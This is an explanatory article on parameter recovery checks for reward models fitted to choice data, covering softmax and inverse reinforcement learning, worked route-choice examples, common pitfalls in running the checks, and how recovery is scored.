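# Parameter recovery checks for reward models fitted to behavior

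## Inferring rewards from behavior, and the problem of checking the result

A parameter recovery check tests a method for estimating, from someone's behavior, what that person wants and how reliably they act on it. A researcher simulates behavior from a model with known settings, applies the method to the simulated behavior, and compares the estimates with the known settings. The check is routine in computational cognitive modeling, the branch of psychology that writes theories of the mind as equations and fits them to data. Economists and machine-learning researchers who estimate preferences use similar checks.

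### Reward models and the softmax rule

A reward model is a function with adjustable weights that assigns to each state, action or outcome a number standing for how much a person values it. In the simplest form the number is a weighted sum of features. Take a commuter who chooses between two roads every morning, and suppose that she cares about two things, saving ten minutes and having a view. The value of road a is then

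V(a) = w₁ · quick(a) + w₂ · scenic(a)

where quick(a) is 1 if the road saves the ten minutes and 0 if not, scenic(a) is 1 if the road has the view and 0 if not, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights that the researcher wants to learn. On some mornings the two roads differ only in speed. On others, when traffic has evened out the times, they differ only in scenery. So she faces two kinds of choice, and each kind bears on one weight.

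No real commuter takes the better road every time, and the researcher therefore also needs a rule that turns values into probabilities. The usual one is the softmax rule, which many authors call the Boltzmann rule:

P(a) = exp(β · V(a)) / Σ_b exp(β · V(b))

The sum runs over all the options b, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably choices follow the modeled values. At β = 0, every option has the same probability; as β grows, the probability of the most valuable option approaches one. Psychologists call β the inverse temperature. With two options, only the difference in value matters, and the rule reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β · difference)). If w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and β = 1, the commuter takes the quick road on about 73 percent of mornings when speed is at stake, and the scenic road on about 62 percent of mornings when scenery is. With β = 3, the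 same weights give 95 and 82 percent.

Researchers explain the randomness in choices in more than one way. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes low-value choices as mistakes or exploration. Economists in the tradition of Daniel McFadden's work of the early 1970s more often assume that the chooser makes no mistakes. In their account, each option carries a momentary extra payoff, or shock, that the chooser feels but the researcher does not see. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities match the softmax rule exactly.

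### Choices with consequences

Many decisions matter mostly for what they lead to. In an influential study of 1987 the economist John Rust modeled the replacement of city bus engines, where the cost falls today and the benefit comes later. The standard description of such problems is the Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present as the common framework of economists and machine-learning researchers. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. (Economists usually write the discount factor as beta. The symbol γ, common in machine learning, avoids the clash with the rationality parameter.)

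An agent who plans in such a world compares actions by their total value Q(s, a), which is today's reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. Rawat and Rust point out a difficulty here: the best policy in a Markov decision process is generally deterministic, with one action for each state. Under a model like that a single deviation has probability zero, and real records are full of deviations. The difficulty goes away if the softmax rule operates on Q, so that P(a | s) is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)). The plan then has to allow for randomness in later choices too, which leads to what the literature calls the soft Bellman equation:

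Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ (1/β) · log Σ_a′ exp(β · Q(s′, a′)) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth approximation to the value of the best action in the next state, and it approaches that value as β grows. Suppose the commuter's road leads to a junction with a scenic exit worth 0.5 and a plain exit worth 0. With β = 1 the junction is worth log(exp(0.5) + exp(0)), about 0.97, which is more than the better exit alone. If the randomness comes from shocks, the surplus is the value of being able to take whichever exit appeals that day.

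### Fitting the weights

Estimation starts with a record of choices and finds the weights that make that record most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose the commuter took the quick road on 73 of 100 mornings when the roads differed only in speed, and the scenic road on 62 of 100 mornings when they differed only in scenery. The choices depend only on the products of β and the weights, so we fix β at 1 to set the scale. Each candidate value of w₁ gives a probability for each of the first hundred choices, and the logarithms of those probabilities add up to the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is −60.9 for w₁ = 0.5, −58.3 for w₁ = 1 and −66.7 for w₁ = 2, so 1 is the best of these candidates. This case is simple enough to solve without a search, because the best estimate of each weight is the logarithm of the observed odds, which is log(73/27), or 0.99, for speed and log(62/38),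 or 0.49, for scenery.

Sequential tasks offer no such shortcut. Rust's solution was the nested fixed point algorithm, which O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes as two nested loops. The outer loop tries a set of reward weights. For each set, the inner loop solves the whole planning problem, converts the resulting values into choice probabilities and computes the likelihood of the recorded behavior. The outer loop then moves toward weights with a higher likelihood. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) notes that the likelihood also contains the probabilities of moving from state to state. These do not depend on the reward parameters, so that term can be left out of the search over weights, although the inner loop still needs the probabilities for planning.

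An estimate can be wrong even when the model is sound and the data are careful. Wilson and Collins warn that the likelihood may have several peaks and that a search algorithm can stop at a lower one, depending on where it started. They recommend many starting points, but concede that there is no fixed rule for how many to use.

### One estimation problem in two fields

Economists call these dynamic discrete choice models. In machine learning, the same task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from observed behavior, given an assumption about how rewards produce actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. O'Briant motivates the task with self-driving cars. Nobody can write down a rule for every traffic situation, but a machine might observe a driver, infer the payoff the driver is pursuing, and use it to plan in situations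 the driver never met.

The two fields developed largely apart, but *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that their most common models are equivalent. In the economists' model, the agent maximizes exactly but receives Gumbel shocks. In maximum-entropy IRL, the agent receives no shocks but earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. If the shocks have a mean of zero and unit scale, and the bonus has a weight of one, both models satisfy the same soft Bellman equation. They then have the same softmax policy, and every sequence of states and actions has the same probability under both. With a discount factor of zero, the agent no longer plans ahead, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the model reduces to the static multinomial logit, the textbook model of one-off choices. The commuter's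 two-road problem is an example.

The equivalence does not cover every IRL method. The early algorithms that O'Briant examines treat noise as wind, meaning that the agent takes the best action with a fixed probability, such as 0.7, and otherwise picks at random among all the actions. Small and large errors are then equally likely, whereas under softmax large errors are rarer. The assumption about noise affects how much the researcher can learn about the reward from a given record.

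The fields differ more in their purposes. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under unobserved conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that economists can learn little about the effects of a tax cut from past variation. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences and computed how the market would settle and how welfare would change under other tax rates. IRL researchers mostly want a machine to behave well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of estimated a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips. An error in the weights probably matters less there, as long as the recommended routes are good, than in a welfare calculation, where it directly affects the result.

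### Checking an answer that nobody can look up

The researcher who estimates the commuter's weight on speed at 0.99 never sees the true value, unlike a weather forecaster, who can check the forecast the next day. Kang observes that the record in such problems contains states, actions and next states but no rewards, which is what makes the problem an inverse one. The researcher can hold back some of the choices and try to predict them, but accurate predictions would not confirm the weights, since several reward functions can account for the same behavior. Asking the commuter is worth doing but does not settle the question either, because she may well know that she prefers the quick road but is unlikely to know by how much on the model's scale.

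Parameter recovery avoids this problem by simulating a person whose true weights are known. The researcher treats the fitted values, 0.99 and 0.49, as the true weights of an imaginary commuter and calls them the generating parameters. The researcher then simulates her choices on the same 200 mornings by drawing at random from the softmax rule with those weights, and runs the same fitting procedure on the new record, a step called the refit. If she happens to take the quick road 70 times and the scenic road 66 times, for example, the refit returns 0.85 and 0.66. Repeating this with fresh draws and other generating parameters shows how closely the procedure recovers the true weights. If the estimates are far off, the fault must lie in the computer code, the estimation method or the design (the states, options and number of choices used to estimate the weights), because the model is true of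 the imaginary commuter by construction. Wilson and Collins remark that, in their experience, a bug in the code is fairly likely.

Several disciplines arrived at this idea. Statisticians call it the parametric bootstrap. They simulate data from a fitted model and refit the model to measure an estimator's bias and spread. Econometricians run Monte Carlo studies, often to compare estimators. O'Briant sets the payoffs on a grid of 25 cells, simulates experts moving about it, and compares how well Rust's algorithm and two early IRL methods recover those payoffs. One of the IRL methods was slightly less accurate than Rust's and up to 27 times faster. Data from real experts could not have supported the accuracy comparison, because nobody knows a real expert's payoffs.

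In psychology, an important early use of parameter recovery concerned choices between gambles. Researchers usually fitted cumulative prospect theory, an influential account of such choices, to each participant separately by maximum likelihood. Its parameters measure, among other things, how much more losses weigh than gains. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, proposed estimating all participants together, so that each person's estimate also draws on the group, and illustrated the method's performance with a recovery study. They concluded that inferences about how people decide can depend crucially on the estimation method, which is a strong reason to test the method on its own. Broomell and Bhatia (2014), in *Parameter recovery for decision modeling using choice data*, examined the gambles used to estimate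 parameters. According to Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, this work formalized how well a given set of choices discriminates between parameter values of the same theory. By the mid-2010s, general guides to cognitive modeling included parameter recovery checks, and Wilson and Collins call them "a crucial part of any model-based analysis".

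### Three questions about a fitted reward model

Readers can easily expect too much of a parameter recovery check. *A computational framework for integrating Predictive processes with evidence Accumulation Models (PAM)* (Visalli, Calistroni and colleagues, 2024) presents new models of fast decisions and uses parameter recovery simulations to "validate" them. The word is fair as a description of the estimation procedure, but it could mislead a reader who took it as a verdict on the theory, because the simulations address one question and leave two others open.

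Parameter recovery checks can help show whether an estimator recovers the parameters used to generate the data. If the commuter really had weights of 1 and 0.5 and chose by the softmax rule, a check would help show whether 200 mornings of choices are enough for this code and method to recover those weights.

Good recovery doesn't show that the model fits the commuter, who may be acting from habit. In one of Wilson and Collins's example models, people tend to repeat whatever they have recently chosen, whether or not it was rewarded. If the commuter took the quick road 73 times largely because she had taken it the time before, the fit would still return 0.99, and simulations from 0.99 would recover just as well. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides notation for the difference. A planner F turns parameters θ into behavior, and an inverse planner G turns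 behavior φ back into parameters. A recovery check compares G(F(θ)) with θ, while a check of whether the model fits a person compares F(G(φ)) with φ. Jarrett and colleagues call F(G(φ)) a projection of the behavior onto what the chosen parameters can express. The first comparison can give a good result even when the second gives a very bad one. Wilson and Collins describe even successful recovery as a "best-case scenario" because the process in a real head is probably more complex than any model of it.

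A model could recover its parameters well, fit the behavior well and still infer a reward that differs from what the person values. For example, a commuter may hurry because she mistakenly believes that her employer logs late arrivals. The fitted weight on speed would then reflect this false belief, and it would shrink if someone corrected her. Jarrett and colleagues note that most earlier work assumes the demonstrator is optimal or nearly optimal and infers a single utility function. Their models have separate parameters for biased beliefs.

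The source of the randomness is also uncertain. It could come from shocks to the commuter's preferences, in which case she wanted the slow road on the 27 mornings she took it, or from mistakes, in which case she took it in error. Both explanations give the same softmax probabilities for her choices, so observing more mornings can't distinguish them. Anyone choosing a road on her behalf has to decide between them on other grounds.

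## How a parameter recovery check is run

A recovery check should use the same task and fitting procedure as the real study, because its purpose is to measure the error of that procedure on that task.

### The steps

1. Fit the model to the real behavior. Keep the estimates, and keep a record of the settings: the optimization routine, the bounds on each parameter, the rule for picking starting points, and any priors. (A prior is a probability distribution over parameter values that the researcher states before seeing the data. It pulls the estimates toward the values it favors.)
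2. Choose generating parameters. They can be the estimates from step 1 or values spread over a wider range.
3. Simulate the same design. The synthetic person faces the same options the same number of times, and chooses at random with the probabilities that the model gives.
4. Refit the model to the synthetic choices, using the code and settings from step 1 and no information about the generating parameters.
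5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh random draws. To cover more than one set of generating parameters, repeat step 2 as well.
6. Compare the refitted values with the generating values.

Researchers can also plan a study by running the check before collecting data, starting at step 2, and lengthening the simulated task until the parameters are recovered well enough. Wilson and Collins, in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, suggest a version for studies that compare two groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers. The researcher sets a proposed difference between the groups' generating parameters, simulates and refits both groups, and runs the planned statistical test on the refitted values. The share of simulated studies in which the test finds the difference is the statistical power of the design.

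### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose a traveler makes 100 choices between two routes. In 50 of them, the routes cost the same but one is ten minutes faster, so the choice depends only on the weight the traveler gives to time. In the other 50, the routes take the same time but one is a pound cheaper, so the choice depends only on the weight given to money.

The researcher sets the generating log-odds to 3 for the ten minutes and 1 for the pound, round numbers close to the estimates from the traveler's real choices. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better option, and under the softmax rule they equal β times the weight. The synthetic traveler therefore takes the faster route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or 95.3 percent, and the cheaper route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73.1 percent.

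To simulate a choice about time, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the faster route if the number is below 0.953. Suppose that after 100 draws the synthetic traveler has taken the faster route 48 times out of 50 and the cheaper route 34 times out of 50.

The refit uses only this synthetic record. For the choices about time, the log-likelihood is 48 · log(p) + 2 · log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the faster route under the candidate log-odds. The log-likelihood is −10.35 for log-odds of 2, −8.43 for 3 and −8.91 for 4. Its maximum is −8.40, at log-odds of log(48/2), or 3.18, which is the estimate for time. For the pound, the estimate is log(34/16), or 0.75.

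The generating value of 3 fits the synthetic choices almost as well as the best estimate does, so an error of 0.18 is not unusual. Errors of this size can still matter. If value rises in proportion to the money saved, ten minutes are worth £3 under the generating values and about £4.20 under the refitted values.

About 9 percent of the synthetic data sets will contain no slow choices. With 50 fast choices out of 50, the likelihood keeps rising as the log-odds grow, so the search stops only at its upper bound and returns that bound as the estimate, whether it is 5 or 10. If the refit uses a different bound from the real fit, the check tests a different procedure from the one applied to the real data. Using a different prior causes the same problem, since a prior that favors moderate values would give a lower estimate than either bound.

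In practice, estimates sometimes land on bounds. The *Parameter Recovery* tutorial for CPM, a Python package for cognitive modeling, prints the refitted values for five synthetic participants. One has a learning rate of exactly 1 and another has an inverse temperature of exactly 10, the highest values the program allows. Each search started from five random points.

Step 5 matters because the error in a single refit is mostly due to chance. For the pound, separate refits scatter around the generating value with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. The average error is therefore uncertain by about 0.03 over 100 refits and about 0.01 over 1,000.

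### Where the generating parameters come from

Testing one pair of generating values is rarely enough, because recovery can be good in one part of the range and bad in another. Wilson and Collins demonstrate this with a synthetic gambler who plays two slot machines 1,000 times. One machine pays out on 20 percent of plays and the other on 80 percent, but the gambler doesn't know this at first. After each play, the gambler's estimate of that machine's value moves toward the result by a fixed fraction of the gap between them. This fraction is the learning rate. The softmax rule then uses β to turn the two estimates into choice probabilities, so the model has two parameters.

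Wilson and Collins drew both parameters at random, simulated a gambler, and refitted the parameters by maximum likelihood. They did this 1,000 times. The refitted values agreed fairly well with the generating values overall, but less well where β was small or large. If β is close to zero, the gambler chooses almost at random, so the choices carry little information about how fast the gambler learns.

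Recovery also fails when the traveler almost always takes the faster route. At log-odds of 6 she would take the slower route about once in 400 choices, and at log-odds of 8 about once in 3,000. A record of 50 choices will usually include no slower routes in either case, so no procedure could tell the two values apart.

Wilson and Collins recommend matching the generating parameters to the values fitted to the real data. If there are no data, they suggest using the range from earlier studies of the same model, or as wide a range as possible if the model is entirely new. They accept recovery failing for values that no real person has, but warn against keeping only the range where recovery works if the estimates from real people fall outside it.

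Published studies differ widely in which parameter values they simulate, and their results answer different questions. The most direct approach is to simulate each participant from that participant's own estimates. Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, studied 60 people who learned by trial and error to press a button for some figures and hold back for others. The researchers simulated 500 data sets from each person's fitted values and refitted them as they had the real data. The correlation between fitted and recovered values was above 0.99 for every parameter. This approach tests whether the procedure would recover these 60 people's parameters if the model and its estimates were exactly right.

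The 0.99 correlation may overstate how well the parameters can be recovered. Kurtenbach and colleagues compared "the original model fit with the synthetic model fit" for each participant, which leaves open whether they averaged the 500 refits first. Averaging would cut the random error by a factor of about 22, but a real participant supplies only one data set. Fitted values also tend to be more spread out than the true ones, which can inflate a correlation.

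Kurtenbach and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for everyone instead of recovering it, because in a task with fully reliable feedback it trades off with the softmax temperature so strongly that the data can't separate them. Their check therefore leaves out any error that arises when a person's learning rate differs from 0.06. They repeated the comparison of their four models with six learning rates between 0.01 and 0.20, and the same model ranked first each time. That supports their choice of model, but it doesn't test the accuracy of the temperature estimates.

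A grid spreads the generating values evenly over a range. In *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort*, Lockwood, Wittmann and colleagues (2022) let people choose between resting for one credit and squeezing a handle for up to ten credits. The credits went to the participant on half of the trials and to an anonymous stranger on the other half. The model reduces the reward by an amount that grows with the square of the effort, and a parameter K sets how steeply that amount grows. Each person has one K for their own rewards, another for the stranger's, and a single β.

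The researchers took 16 values for each K, from 0 to 1.5, and 101 values of β, from 0 to 10. They created a synthetic participant for each of the 25,856 combinations, adding a little random noise to each parameter to fill the gaps between grid points. They then refitted the model to each participant's data from ten random starting points and kept the best fit. The correlations between the true and recovered values were 0.98 for each K and 0.80 for β.

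This is good evidence that the task can measure K over the range the researchers considered possible, but weaker evidence that it can do so for typical participants. The median fitted K was 0.07 for the participant's own rewards and 0.15 for the stranger's, so most synthetic people disliked effort far more than the real ones did. The correlation over the whole grid could be high even if the procedure could not reliably distinguish 0.07 from 0.15 in one person.

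Grids also grow quickly with the number of parameters. Trying 16 values for each of five parameters would require more than a million synthetic participants. Drawing parameter values at random avoids this problem, and Rosenbaum, Grassie and Hartley (2022) did so for models with up to five parameters in *Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory*. Their participants, aged 8 to 27, chose between machines that paid out points, some reliably and some only half of the time. The researchers preferred a model with one learning rate for results that are better than expected and another for results that are worse.

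For each model, Rosenbaum and colleagues simulated 10,000 participants and drew every parameter uniformly from its possible range (0 to 1 for the learning rates and roughly 0 to 30 for β). In the preferred model, the correlations between simulated and recovered values were 0.79 and 0.88 for the two learning rates and 0.90 for β. Across all four models, the correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.90. Like the grid, uniform draws test whether the procedure works anywhere in the range. Rosenbaum and colleagues also reported reasonably good recovery within the range of differences between the two learning rates found in their real sample.

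The refits used priors that didn't match the uniform draws. The prior for β was a gamma distribution. The researchers did the fitting in MATLAB, and under its usual convention this prior puts only about 4 percent of its weight above 15. Half of the synthetic participants had a β above 15, so the prior would have pulled their estimates down. This makes the check a demanding test of the procedure, but it tests a population that was unlikely under the researchers' own priors.

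To learn how a study would turn out with new people from the same population, researchers can draw parameters from the estimated group distribution. This requires a hierarchical fit, which estimates each parameter's group distribution together with the individual values. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2021), in *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences*, fitted a hierarchical model to data from 51 students, who each made 420 choices about gains and losses. They then drew parameters for 100 synthetic data sets from the fitted distributions. All the correlations between generating and recovered values were above 0.55.

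Before simulating, Oba and colleagues added 1 to every inverse temperature to make the choices less random. In one version of their model, the students' average inverse temperature was about 3.5 for gains and 3.1 for losses, so adding 1 raised it by around 30 percent. This made the synthetic students more consistent than the real ones, so the check probably overstates how well the procedure would work on another 51 students.

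A recovery check can combine a grid with realistic differences between people. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, Simoens, Verguts and Braem (2024) had people gamble in two virtual casinos, one where the better slot machine stayed the same and one where it kept changing. For the recovery check, they set up 64 combinations of group averages. They drew 36 synthetic people around each combination, as many as in their first experiment, with the same spread as the real participants. They then refitted each group with the hierarchical procedure they had used on the real data, and the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. Simulating whole groups matters for a hierarchical fit because each person's estimate depends on everyone else's, so refitting the synthetic people one at a time would have tested a different estimator.

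A researcher who already has data can reasonably simulate from both the fitted parameter values and a wider range. Simulations from the fitted values measure how accurate recovery is near the participants' estimated parameters, and the wider range shows how far from those estimates recovery starts to fail.

### When choices have consequences

None of the traveler's choices affects a later one, so the simulation can reuse the list of 100 choices exactly. In a sequential task, the synthetic agent's earlier choices affect its later ones, so the CPM library tutorial changes which option's value the model updates. The model updates the value of the option the person chose when it is fitted to a real person's data, but in a simulation it draws a choice from its own probabilities and updates the value of that option.

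This works because the tutorial's data file lists the reward each option would have given on every trial. Many real records lack this information. For example, a driving log has no travel times for roads the driver didn't take. An experimenter in a laboratory knows the rules of the task and can compute what would have happened, but a researcher working with field data has to estimate those rules, and the estimates become part of the simulation.

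Synthetic agents will also reach states that the person never visited. Suppose a driver passes a junction on 50 mornings and takes the main road every time. If the fitted log-odds in favor of the main road are 3, a synthetic driver will take the side road at least once in about 91 percent of simulations of those 50 mornings. The simulation then needs rewards and further choices for the side road, but the researcher has no observations to base them on.

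These excursions can make the check overstate how well the weights can be recovered, because the synthetic record includes choices in states that are missing from the real one, and those choices may reveal more about the weights. A simple precaution is to compare the states that the real and synthetic agents visited. Another option is to keep the real sequence of states and simulate only the choice in each. This preserves the information in the real record but ignores that the person could have reached other states.

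Refitting also takes much more computation when the agent plans ahead. Simulating an agent requires solving the planning problem once for each set of generating parameters, but refitting with Rust's nested algorithm requires solving it again for every set of weights the search tries. If each search tries 200 sets of weights and each refit runs a search from ten starting points, one refit needs 2,000 solutions and 500 refits need a million. Kurtenbach and colleagues used 1,000 starting points for each real participant. If they did the same for all 30,000 synthetic data sets, their check took 30 million searches, which is practical only because their model involves no planning.

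### Full and partial refits

Many analyses of sequential behavior run in stages. The researcher might first estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state, then fit the reward weights. A full refit repeats every stage on synthetic data. To save time, some researchers run a partial refit, which repeats only the last stage and reuses the earlier results, so it leaves out errors from the earlier stages.

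Suppose a side road saves ten minutes on half of all mornings, and the traveler knows this. If a guaranteed saving of ten minutes adds 3 to the log-odds of taking the side road, a 50 percent chance of it adds 1.5. The researcher doesn't know the chance and estimates it from 20 mornings of traffic data. If the side road was faster on 8 of them, the estimate is 0.4. Even with enough choices to measure the log-odds of 1.5 perfectly, the researcher would conclude that a guaranteed saving adds 1.5 / 0.4, or 3.75.

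A partial refit can't reveal this error. The researcher simulates a traveler with a weight of 3.75 and a chance of 0.4, which gives log-odds of 1.5 again. The refit divides by the same 0.4 and returns 3.75, apart from random error in the choices. In a full refit, the researcher would also simulate 20 new mornings of traffic each time and re-estimate the chance from them. The recovered weights would then scatter more widely and better reflect how uncertain the original estimate was.

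Partial refits are still useful for locating a problem. If the last stage can't recover the weights even from correct inputs, collecting more traffic data won't help. But readers need to know which stages the researcher repeated, because a good result applies only to those stages.

### How a check becomes too easy

A refit can repeat every stage of the original fit and still use information that the original fit didn't have. The simplest example is starting the search at the generating parameters. Researchers may do this to save time, since the best estimate is usually nearby, but they can't do it with real data because the true values are unknown.

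Starting the search at the generating values can hide failures of the search. Wilson and Collins found several peaks in the likelihood of a simplified learning model with two parameters, one for working memory and one for the learning rate. A search that starts at the generating values will probably climb the nearest peak, so recovery looks good. On real data, where those values are unknown, the search could start near another peak and stay there.

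Suppose, in the extreme case, that a bug makes the search return its starting point. If the refit of the traveler's simulated choices starts at 3 and 1, it returns 3 and 1, and recovery is perfect. The same program would return zero for both weights if it started at zero on her real choices, implying that she cares about neither time nor money.

After the ordinary refit is finished, the researcher can run one extra search starting from the generating values and compare the likelihoods. If the extra search finds a clearly higher likelihood, the ordinary starting points missed the best peak, and the procedure needs more starting points.

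A recovery check can also miss a bug in code that the simulation and the refit share. Suppose the function that computes values swaps the labels of time and money. The simulation then applies the log-odds of 3, meant for time, to the choices about money, and the refit estimates them from those choices and labels them as time. The check recovers both values correctly, but on the real data the program would report the traveler's weight on money as her weight on time. Writing the simulator separately, ideally without looking at the fitting code, makes such mistakes much easier to find.

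An approximate planner can have the same effect. Exact planning is often too slow, so researchers use planners that look only a few steps ahead or treat similar states as identical. Suppose the faster route also leaves the traveler's car in a better place, which saves another ten minutes the next morning. Each saving adds 1.5 to the log-odds that she takes the faster route, for a total of 3. A model fitted with a planner that doesn't look past the first day attributes all 3 to the first saving, which is twice the correct value.

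If the researcher simulates from that estimate with the same planner, the synthetic traveler's log-odds are 3 and the refit returns 3. The error cancels out, so the estimate appears accurate. If the researcher believes that the traveler plans only one day ahead, the short horizon is part of the model and belongs in the simulation. But if the approximation is only meant to save time, a better test is to simulate with a more accurate planner and refit with the fast one. In this example, simulating with a two-day planner and a generating value of 1.5 would give a refitted value of about 3, and the researcher would see the problem. This often adds little computation, because the slow planner runs only once for each set of generating parameters.

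## How recovery is scored

After the refits, the researcher has two parameter values for each synthetic person, the one used to generate the behavior and the one estimated from it. Most published checks summarize these pairs with a correlation, which can be high when the estimates are badly off and low when they are accurate.

### Scores for one weight

In the traveler example, the traveler makes 50 choices between two routes that differ in price by a pound. A researcher could simulate five such travelers, with log-odds of taking the cheaper route between 0 and 2, and refit the model to each one's choices.

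| Generating value | Cheaper route taken | Refitted value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 of 50 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 38 of 50 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 37 of 50 | 1.05 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 46 of 50 | 2.44 | 0.44 |

Write θᵢ for the generating value of person i, θ̂ᵢ for the refitted value, eᵢ = θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ for the error and n for the number of people. Two scores use the errors directly:

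mean error = (1/n) Σ eᵢ

root mean squared error (RMSE) = √( (1/n) Σ eᵢ² )

The mean error is only 0.03 because the positive and negative errors nearly cancel. The RMSE is 0.33, which is closer to the typical size of the error for one person. The squared RMSE equals the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors, so the RMSE reflects both bias and noise.

With m and m̂ for the averages of the generating and refitted values, the correlation is

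r = Σ (θᵢ − m)(θ̂ᵢ − m̂) / √( Σ (θᵢ − m)² · Σ (θ̂ᵢ − m̂)² )

and the regression line that predicts refitted values from generating values has

slope = r · SD(θ̂) / SD(θ), intercept = m̂ − slope · m

where SD is the standard deviation. Perfect recovery gives a correlation of 1, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The five travelers give 0.93, 1.13 and −0.10, and with so few people the last two could easily differ from 1 and 0 by chance.

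If the fitting program also reports an interval for each estimate, the researcher can compute coverage, the share of intervals that contain the generating value. For 95 percent intervals, coverage should be about 95 percent. It is the only score that tests whether the reported uncertainty is accurate.

Failed fits can distort coverage. When the log-odds for the ten minutes are 3, synthetic records with no slow choices give no usable interval. The standard interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contains the value 3 in 88 percent of all records, but coverage rises to 97 percent if the researcher drops the failed fits without saying so. Failed fits can also distort the mean error, which is about 0.22 if the search stops at an upper bound of 5 and about 0.66 if it stops at 10. The median error is 0.18 in both cases, so it helps to report the median and the number of estimates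 that landed on a bound.

When a model has more than one weight, the errors may be related. This is scored as the correlation between the error in one parameter and the error in another across synthetic data sets. The traveler's two errors are independent because separate choices determine them, but in many other designs the errors rise and fall together. If a refit returns 3.6 and 1.2 instead of 3 and 1, both weights are 20 percent too high, but ten minutes are still worth £3. An error correlation can therefore show that the ratio of two parameters is safe to interpret even when their separate values are not. *Improving parameter recovery for conflict drift-diffusion models* reports such a case in models of fast decisions. White and colleagues had found pairs of parameters that trade off against each other, and they resolved the problem by scoring the ratio of each pair.

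Wilson and Collins, in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, suggest also checking whether the recovered values are correlated when the generating values were not. Without this check, a researcher might conclude that patient people also tend to be consistent, when the fitting procedure produced the correlation.

### What a correlation leaves out

Suppose a mistake in the code halves every estimate. The correlation for the five travelers stays at 0.93, but the slope falls from 1.13 to 0.57 and the RMSE rises from 0.33 to 0.60. Correlation doesn't change when every estimate is multiplied by the same positive number, or when the same number, such as 10, is added to each. Even estimates that were exactly half the generating values would have a correlation of 1 with them.

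Whether such errors matter depends on how the estimates are used. A researcher who only wants to know whether older people make decisions more slowly needs estimates in the right order. *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort* scores recovery with rank correlations, which range from 0.84 to 0.98, and describes the result as well-preserved rank ordering, which is what rank correlations measure. But an economist who wants the price of ten minutes needs accurate values, because an error that halved only one of the two weights would double or halve that price.

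A good correlation can coexist with large errors even when no one has made a mistake. Sfeir, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework*, simulated 100 data sets of 83 people who each chose 20 times between a route that always takes five minutes and a route with an uncertain travel time. Their model sorts people into two classes, each with its own learning rate and rationality parameters. Alongside correlations, they report

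R² = 1 − Σ eᵢ² / Σ (θᵢ − m)²

which compares the estimates with the crude method of assigning everybody the average generating value. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than the crude method. For one class's rationality parameter in a driving simulator, the correlation was 0.78 and the mean error was close to zero, but R² was only 0.42. The squared errors were therefore 58 percent as large as those of the crude method. The generating values ran from 0.1 to 2, and the typical error was roughly 0.45. It would not be safe to call one class much more consistent than another on the strength of such an estimate.

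### The spread of the generating values

A correlation also depends on how different the synthetic people are from one another. Suppose each estimate is the true value plus an independent error. The covariance between the true values and the estimates is then the variance of the true values, and the correlation becomes

r = SD(true) / √( SD(true)² + SD(error)² )

Estimating a person's log-odds from about 20 choices over a pound gives an error SD of 0.5. If people's true log-odds have an SD of 1, the correlation between true and estimated values is 0.89 and R² is 0.75. If the true SD is 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.45 and R² to −3. Each person's estimate is just as accurate as before, but the differences between people are now smaller than the errors. Assigning everyone the average would then be far more accurate than using the individual estimates.

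Researchers don't know the true spread of the weights, and simulating from the fitted values overstates it. In the second group, the fitted values vary because people differ (SD 0.25) and because the estimates contain errors (SD 0.5), so their SD is √(0.25² + 0.5²), or 0.56. Using them as generating values gives a correlation of 0.56 / √(0.56² + 0.5²), or 0.75, although the real people's estimates correlate with their true weights at 0.45.

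Drawing generating values from a wider range raises the score further. *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* draws them evenly between the smallest and largest fitted values, after removing outliers. With about 130 people and a bell-shaped spread of estimates, the drawn values have an SD around 1.5 times that of the fitted values. The table applies several choices of generating values to the second group, assuming the error SD stays at 0.5.

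| Generating values | SD | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The true log-odds | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| The fitted values | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| An even draw between the lowest and highest fitted values | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| An even draw over a range of 6 | 1.73 | 0.96 |

If a prior pulls the estimates toward the group average, the score is biased downward instead. With the best such prior, the estimates in this example have an SD of only 0.11, and simulating from them gives a recovery correlation of 0.22.

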